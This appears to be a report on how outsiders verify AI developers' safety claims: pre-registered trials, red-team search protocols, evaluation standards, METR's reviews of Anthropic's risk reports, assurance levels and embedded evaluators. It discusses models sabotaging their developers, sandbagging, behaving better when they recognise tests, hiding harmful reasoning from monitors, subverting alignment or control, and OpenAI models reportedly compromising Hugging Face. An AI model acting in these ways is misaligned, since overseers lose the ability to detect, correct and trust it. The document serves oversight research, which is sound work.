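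An observer in the room can see whether staff help participants and whether the control group uses AI. Unannounced visits work best, but a few may not be enough. In a trial with 39 sessions, if staff helped improperly in four, an observer who attended five at random would have a 44% chance of being present for at least one of the four.

A second party with custody of the data receives each measurement as the instruments produce it. A hash reveals later changes to a file, but the developer can still refuse to hand the file over, whereas a custodian already has it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that contracts could include rules for placing evaluators' notes in escrow (with a neutral third party), and warns that too much developer control over notes and records could undermine an assessment's credibility.

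### How the Active Site trial used them

Active Site registered its trial of AI help for laboratory novices before participants began work. It filed a separate, more detailed analysis plan after the trial started but, according to Hong and colleagues, before the analysts learned who was in which group.

An independent statistician assigned people to groups with a program that took its starting value from the NIST Randomness Beacon, a public service that regularly publishes random numbers. Active Site had registered which beacon timestamps it would use. If those times were still in the future when it registered them, nobody could try several random numbers and keep the one that put the strongest participants in a particular group.

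Two coordinators who knew the group assignments collected the samples but had no part in designing the study, judging the samples or analysing the data. Participants labelled their samples with secret codes, and staff judged samples from both groups in mixed batches. Much of the judging relied on instruments, such as an automatic cell counter, and an outside company sequenced the DNA.

A separate committee of three people, who also didn't know which group each participant was in, decided who had taken part fully enough to count in a second analysis. Its decisions mattered because AI's advantage in growing cells was statistically significant only in that analysis. The paper thanks one of the three for helping with the study's design and operations, so the committee was not fully independent of the project.

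These safeguards let a reader check some claims much better than others.

| Claim | What a reader can check | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the core workflow was the main outcome from the start | The registration and its date | That there was no earlier, unreported trial |
| Chance decided who got AI | The public program and the beacon's numbers | The list of participants that went into the program |
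| The analysts fixed their plan before they knew which group did better | The plan and its filing date | The date on which they learned the groups |
| Judges didn't know whose sample they had | The description of the procedure | That staff followed it |
| The reported figures follow from the data | The published analysis code | The original measurements |

An outside observer could have strengthened the fourth claim, and an outside custodian the fifth. The paper describes neither.

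The registration also shows how the plan changed. Active Site originally planned to compare the groups with a z-test, which is unreliable when few people succeed. It later switched to Fisher's exact test, which works with small numbers. By then the researchers evidently knew that few people had succeeded overall, but not how many had in each group.

The change did not affect the conclusion on the main outcome, but it may have mattered for growing cells. Fisher's test gives P = 0.059 for that task, just short of significance, while the simplest form of the z-test gives about 0.04. The task also had enough successes, since 95 people completed it. A sceptic could point out that the switch favoured a finding of no uplift, which would suit AI companies. The best answer is that the researchers chose one test for all the outcomes while they were still blind to the groups, which is why the filing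 date matters.

The researchers were also still blind when they lowered the threshold for producing the virus to a fifth of the original amount. They lowered it because the trial had supplied too little DNA to make more. A blind change can still make a task easier or harder, but the researchers can't use it to favor one group.

The pooled estimate of a 1.4-fold improvement has much less protection, because the researchers decided to pool the tasks only after the main analysis had proved uninformative. They fitted four statistical models and chose one by testing how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. All four gave broadly similar pooled estimates, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain the result. But the estimate is still best treated as a hypothesis to test in the next trial, and Active Site could register the same model before that trial starts.

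### Fixing the terms of a red-team search

Before red-teamers start searching for attacks, they can agree with the developer on almost everything other than the attacks themselves and deposit that agreement. They can't register the attacks in advance because they don't yet know what they will try.

The agreement should name the exact version of the model and its safeguards, the kinds of request to test, and the type of attacker that the testers represent. It should also define a successful attack. If it requires a jailbreak to work on 75% of requests, the developer can't raise that threshold after someone finds one that works on 80%.

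Fixing the number of search hours in advance prevents the developer from ending the search at a convenient moment. Suppose a team needs 100 hours on average to find a serious flaw and has the same chance of success in every hour. It would find nothing about 61% of the time in 50 hours and about 14% of the time in 200 hours, so a developer free to choose when to stop could often report a clean result.

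During the search, each tester should log hours and attempts as they happen, including abandoned ideas. The log should separate human work from unattended program runs, because otherwise a claim of 1,000 hours might include nights when nobody was working. Depositing a hash of each day's log would make it hard to add hours later.

The organisers should also record how they chose the testers, what experience each tester has and whether any have attacked the same developer's systems before. Beginners may fail to get past even weak safeguards. A trusted checker could confirm the testers' qualifications without publishing their names.

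For an important claim, two teams can search the same frozen version for flaws at the same time, with the same instructions and budget and no contact. Each deposits its findings with a third party before seeing the other's. The developer then can't publish only the less successful team's report, and readers can see roughly how much the result depends on who searched. The overlap between the two sets of findings also allows a rough estimate of how many flaws both teams missed. Someone outside both teams should decide which findings are the same flaw, using a rule fixed in advance and without knowing who submitted what.

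Parallel searches cost twice as much, and the developer can't repair the test version until both teams finish, though it can still repair the version that customers use.

### What three standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for how developers report chemical and biological question sets. Its 28 criteria cover the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, elicitation, scores, comparisons with people and the interpretation of results. Under the standard, developers should state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, whether they registered those conditions in advance, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. If a detail is too hazardous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent third party and include that party's statement in the report.

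Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), three of STREAM's creators, used it to score reports from spring 2025 in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They found that OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The best result for any test in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report was 11 of 23, and in Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report it was 5 of 19. None of the three reports gave an example question, full details of elicitation or concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusions.

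Those reports came out before STREAM, so the scores show developers' starting point, not whether they ignored the standard. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. They also chose companies that already disclosed more than most.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, not for developers' own tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) explains that evaluators must have enough access, computing power and time, and must control the scope, the methods and how the results are presented. At a minimum, they must be able to send the model any questions they choose. They must also disclose conflicts of interest.

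The Forum reports early adoption of AEF-1, but there seem to be no published compliance scores, and evaluators fill in the checklist themselves. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the checklist misses obvious conflicts. It covers whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left one or are discussing a job with one. He cites METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, in which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No", which was accurate but not very informative. The example comes from METR's own disclosures, so METR had volunteered more than the question required. Bak-Coleman contrasts AEF-1 with the journal *PNAS*, which treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. METR's *Progress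 Report* (2025) says that its staff contributed to both AEF-1 and STREAM.

In July 2026, the *Best Practice* guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science endorsed pre-registration for AI evaluations. The guide uses the term to mean reviewing and approving the experiments, and even a draft report, before the evaluator starts setting up the model. A draft with blanks for the numbers makes it harder to leave out an unwelcome result.

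The guide also recommends tuning prompts and settings on separate questions from those used for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests 2 to 5 questions for exploration, 70–80% of the set for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. This prevents an evaluator from adjusting the prompt until the score on the final questions looks right. However, the final score is noisier because it is based on fewer questions. With a set of 200, the final test might have only 50, and the score's standard deviation between runs could be as high as 7 points.

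Evaluators should record the settings they discarded and label each log as debugging, development or final, so that nobody can present a lucky development run as the official result. But the guide is for outside evaluators, and no one appears to have measured how well developers' reports match it. Neither the guide nor STREAM's criteria cover uplift studies or red-teaming, and the guide refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to agent tests. Both documents are therefore most detailed about question sets, the easiest tests for outsiders to re-run.

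### Where the safeguards fall short

A registered test can still fail to detect a real difference. OpenAI's o3 report used a version of a virology test with one correct choice per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When the test's creators later ran their recommended version, which requires a model to identify every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Registering the easier version would have prevented OpenAI from switching formats after seeing the scores, but the scores would still not have shown the improvement. Active Site's trial was registered but too small to detect a moderate effect.

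An observer in a laboratory sees only what the developer shows, and can't tell whether the model on the screen is the version named in the report. A custodian of the data can't tell whether the developer ran another trial elsewhere and never sent the results.

A developer could hide a real effect by running several trials and publishing only the most reassuring one. If AI does help, a trial with 80% power still has a 20% chance of missing the effect, so a developer who ran three such trials would have a 49% chance of getting at least one reassuring result to publish. Unpublished studies are common enough for this to matter, although there can be good reasons for secrecy. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers, three were unlikely to be published because of proprietary or security concerns.

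Requiring developers to register every trial before it starts, and to report its result, would solve this problem. A public entry could give only the sponsor, the number of participants, the main outcome and the expected end date, while a trusted body held the hazardous details. Readers could then see that a developer had started three trials and reported one. A developer could still leave a trial off the register, but it would gain little if governments and other readers gave no weight to unregistered results.

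## Reviewing a developer's claims from inside the company

Some of the most important claims developers make rest on several kinds of evidence rather than a single test. Anthropic, for example, argues in its risk reports that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. It bases this argument on test scores, training records, staff surveys and its experience of using the model, so there is no one procedure for an outside checker to repeat. The checker can instead ask whether the evidence exists, whether Anthropic has described it correctly and whether it supports the conclusion.

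An auditor would call this kind of review mostly inspection and inquiry. The reviewer reads the full report and the internal documents behind it, breaks the argument into separate claims, and questions staff about the gaps. The reviewer then publishes a judgment, usually after the developer has had a chance to remove confidential details. METR has reviewed four of Anthropic's arguments this way since October 2025, running few new experiments of its own.

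### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Sabotage here means a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from its tests for harmful goals, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below a threshold for dangerous autonomy.

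METR asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that METR expected its conclusions to depend on. It had used a similar list when testing OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. A checklist is weak in that the developer fills it in, but METR followed up on some of Anthropic's statements. It asked how the company had calculated the growth in computing power between models and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic replied partly in writing and partly in calls with staff. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

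METR then assessed the information and reasoning behind each of 16 claims and said whether it agreed. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two. Several of its objections needed no new data. Anthropic had cited Opus 4's weakness against jailbreaks as a sign that the model was unreliable at complex tasks, and METR answered that this weakness was barely evidence of such unreliability. Anthropic had also argued that a model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because the company would then give it less to do. METR pointed out that such a model might be waiting for a better opportunity. METR's main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory act on bad goals "instinctively", without writing down any reasoning that testers could read. METR thought this unlikely and still agreed that the overall risk was low.

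Anthropic revised its report during the review. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists 3 and 9. The revisions improved the report, but the published verdict therefore applies to a document METR had helped to correct. In 2026, METR began reviewing the original and revised versions separately, and it recommends that readers start with its review of the original.

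Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR judged them by four criteria:

- their scope
- whether the stated reasons for them were sound
- whether they struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's
- whether they affected any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report

The redactions were fairly small, and Anthropic marked each one in place. They covered details of how it trains models and filters training data, how its models differ, and what its researchers were working on. METR accepted the redactions and considered only the estimates and details comparing successive models material to its assessment. Anthropic added a public statement, on METR's advice, that it had shared such information.

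In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR saw five passages that are missing from the public version. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. It worried that Opus 4.6 might have behaved better in tests because it recognised them as tests, and it noted some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Anyone could have checked that evidence, but it isn't available before a model's release.

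In May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field, but it did not accept Anthropic's evidence. Part of that evidence was an internal survey about the use of the model. METR objected that the survey had too few participants, gave them too few answer options and framed its questions badly. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

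Besides the published results, METR saw the list of survey questions, details of how Anthropic had followed up with participants, an internal review of the report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster AI research. Even so, it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. By May it also had results from its own tests of Opus 4.6, and there were no public reports of the model automating R&D in a key field. METR agreed with Anthropic partly for reasons that Anthropic hadn't given, so a headline saying only that METR agreed would have been misleading.

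The fourth review shows what a checker can learn by comparing the public and private versions of a document. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered an overall factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

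In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Rerunning an evaluation could not have revealed how Anthropic's private estimate differed from its public wording.

### The assessment of research speed at Anthropic

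METR published that review together with a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In the study, METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the change was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and they held about 15 interviews.

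Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from different stages of training, figures for staffing and computing power, estimates of how much AI was speeding up research, and forecasts for a future model. According to Brinsa, this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models. It had tried unreleased models earlier in the year for its Frontier Risk Report, when it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as described in METR's *Progress Report March* (2026).

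METR began with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. It estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

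The later speedup would also look larger than it was if the comparison period before late 2025 was unusually slow for Anthropic. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR then looked for the cause of the acceleration, and was confident that it wasn't faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI contributed 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR reached the 80% estimate by weighing several kinds of evidence, so a checker has no formula to re-run.

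METR got explanations from the interviews that it could not get from the scores. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait for computing power to run it, and many experiments produce no useful result.

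Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the multiple were near 1.3 or 3. They based this conclusion on the benchmark analysis and on other evidence that METR was not allowed to publish.

### How much a reader can verify

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but not what it showed.

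The benchmark trend is the easiest part to check. An outsider can run public benchmarks on Anthropic's released models and fit a new trend. But Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could explain the data as a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. The scores of internal models make a lasting acceleration more plausible, but outsiders can't test those models, so they have to trust Anthropic's scores, as METR did.

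A reader can also check the reasoning that leads from METR's published conclusions to a policy question. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and the increase to be plausibly due to AI.

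Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared METR's public findings with these conditions and concluded that Anthropic had probably already met them. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the project and hadn't seen the unredacted report, so other readers can follow the argument and question it. For example, METR's comparison period ran until October 2025, and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much may have differed from the average over that period.

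Readers cannot apply either kind of check to the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. Readers learn that METR found no obvious ones, but not where it looked. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, which is useful but not independent confirmation.

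In the October 2025 review, the missing details were mostly secondary, and METR could say that leaving them out was reasonable. By November 2026, the question was how Anthropic does its research, so the best evidence was also the most commercially sensitive. The same conflict between providing evidence and protecting trade secrets is likely to arise whenever an assessment concerns a developer's most valuable methods.

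### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to rate how much confidence readers should have in an audit. The level depends mainly on how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and mainly assesses a particular system | The best existing practice, and the proposed minimum for leading developers |
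| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted when assessing systems and internal processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Testing one model, with some background information from the developer, fits the first level. The second level requires more of the work METR did at Anthropic, including reading internal records, questioning staff and comparing their accounts with the data. An auditor might also examine how the company allocates computing power and how its managers make safety decisions.

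At the third and fourth levels, the auditor needs ways to check whether the records are complete and genuine. Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilots to make this possible. Attestations from sealed hardware could help.

On this scale, METR's November assessment looks closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1, since it covered the company's research as a whole and used a lot of private data. It was still far from AAL-4. METR saw what Anthropic chose to provide, and 15 interviews can reveal inconsistencies but can't rule out a coordinated omission. There is no sign of one, but an assurance level is meant to describe what the auditor could have detected.

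The levels describe only what the auditor can know. An AAL-4 audit could leave the auditor nearly certain, but if the published report is heavily redacted, readers still have only the auditor's word. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest sending unredacted reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, while the public gets a summary. They also recommend a body to inspect the auditors, as the PCAOB does in finance. Staff of METR and Apollo Research helped write the paper, and both organisations could gain work and influence if developers adopted its proposals.

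### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies called for slowing the development of the most advanced models, with embedded evaluators as a first step. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a commitment to give outside evaluators access to training, evaluation and deployment similar to what employees have. Apollo welcomed the commitment but warned that it might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers gave their findings little weight.

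The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on 18 September, with more than 100 signatories. Besides the rules on ownership and payment described earlier, the signatories want developers to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree. They also want evaluators to be able to speak to staff one-on-one and to the company's board directly, to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits, and to keep their funding even if their findings are unflattering.

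Apollo proposes to organise the work around claims that the developer makes and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods its developer uses to align or control it:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
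3. The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
4. The developer would detect any reasoning that led to it.

Checking the first claim requires access to training data and records of how the developer rewarded the model. The second is the closest to an ordinary evaluation, and an outsider with the right version of the model could test it again. To check the fourth, an evaluator could plant known examples and see whether the developer's staff and software detect them.

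One confirmed attempt would disprove the third claim, but an evaluator can't prove that there were none by reading a sample of sessions. If an evaluator reads 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and finds no attempts, the true rate is probably below one session in 1,000, because at that rate the chance of missing every attempt would be about 5%. Across a million sessions, there could still be several hundred attempts. A program could search every session, but it would make the errors that AI readers make. The evaluator should therefore report an upper limit on how often attempts could have happened, rather than simply mark the claim as verified.

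Stating claims in advance also makes clearer what would count against the developer. In May 2026, METR pointed out that Anthropic's survey provided little evidence about the risk it was supposed to measure. If the two sides had agreed beforehand on what evidence would support or contradict the claim, they might have found this problem before Anthropic ran the survey.

OpenAI put part of this plan into practice on 16 November by signing agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months on questions that closely match the four claims. METR planned to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. METR could also sample saved versions of the model, so its work would combine reviewing records with running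 new tests.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Altman had promised access like an employee's, while the agreements give each team access to selected models and data. OpenAI said the agreements met its commitments under a separate accord with the White House.

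The rules on publication differ too:

| Arrangement | What the developer may remove | What the evaluator may tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depend on it |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect the conclusions |
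| AI Evaluator Forum's proposal | Only what would harm critical interests such as security, privacy or intellectual property, and only for a limited time | The methods, findings, access and terms |

The time limit in the Forum's proposal could help readers most. Details that would help a competitor today may be of little use to one in two years, and publishing them then would let outsiders check METR's judgment.

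Apollo's agreement also restricts its use of staff interviews. Apollo can publish information from them only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal. This rule makes OpenAI accountable for what its employees tell Apollo, but it also lets OpenAI keep an awkward remark out of the report unless Apollo finds other proof.

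### Does access produce evidence?

Supporters of inside review argue that it provides evidence that no rerun can. Apollo Research points out that outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before release. By then, the company may have been using the model internally for months, giving it opportunities to cause harm. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as how staff respond to worrying behavior, which a test of the model can't reveal. Apollo thinks tests of the finished model couldn't have caught the incident in which OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

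Critics don't dispute that such evidence exists. The title of an article from the think tank Brookings, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, sums up their objection. The article discusses how to make sure outside access produces useful results. METR's November assessment gives the objection some support. METR had excellent access by past standards, but most of what it learned reached the public as a judgment without the evidence behind it.

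An evaluator can also do careful work on the wrong question. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important risks or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. A developer could invite evaluators to examine one training run and then cite their visit as proof that the whole company is safe.

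Supporters can answer that inside reviewers have already contradicted developers on important points. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and questioned its public wording in November. Apollo's four claims also address the problem of narrow questions, because evaluators have to report which claims they couldn't assess. Critics could still ask who decides what the evaluator sees. In the November assessment, Anthropic could decline requests, and METR can't know what it would have found in records it didn't know to ask for.

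The two camps overlap. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the Center for Democracy and Technology's article, also signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter in a personal capacity. The letter describes embedded evaluation as an addition to public transparency and wider access for researchers. The camps still disagree, largely about how much weight a reader should give an inside review while developers control the terms.

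Evaluators depend on developers in several ways. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it received free tokens, and it lists five large AI companies among its past partners. Apollo Research generally asks the companies it works for to pay a market rate. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) forbids payment that depends on the result and bars staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest. These rules address direct incentives, but a developer still might not invite a harsh evaluator back, and evaluators might still hope to work for the developer one day.

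Readers have less reason to treat Goodfire's findings as an independent check than those of the other three evaluators at OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz, Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and he thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The Information also reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down. Its findings may well still make OpenAI's models safer.

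Developers can reasonably reply that companies would stop allowing inside reviews if every review exposed valuable research methods, and that publishing those methods could speed up the competition the September commitments were meant to slow. These are good reasons to withhold some evidence from the public, but not to withhold it from every other qualified reviewer.

Having a second evaluator review the same records would be the nearest equivalent to a rerun. As with parallel red-team searches, comparing the evaluators' separate conclusions would show how much the result depends on the reviewer. That could matter here because METR's team was not unanimous, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. A second review wouldn't reveal records that Anthropic had withheld from both teams.

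A government with the power to demand documents could get around that limit. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask to see METR's full report and whatever else Anthropic knows, and endorses a proposal to subpoena the company. Investigators could then compare METR's conclusions with the redacted evidence and look for relevant records that METR never received, without revealing to competitors the details Anthropic wants to protect.
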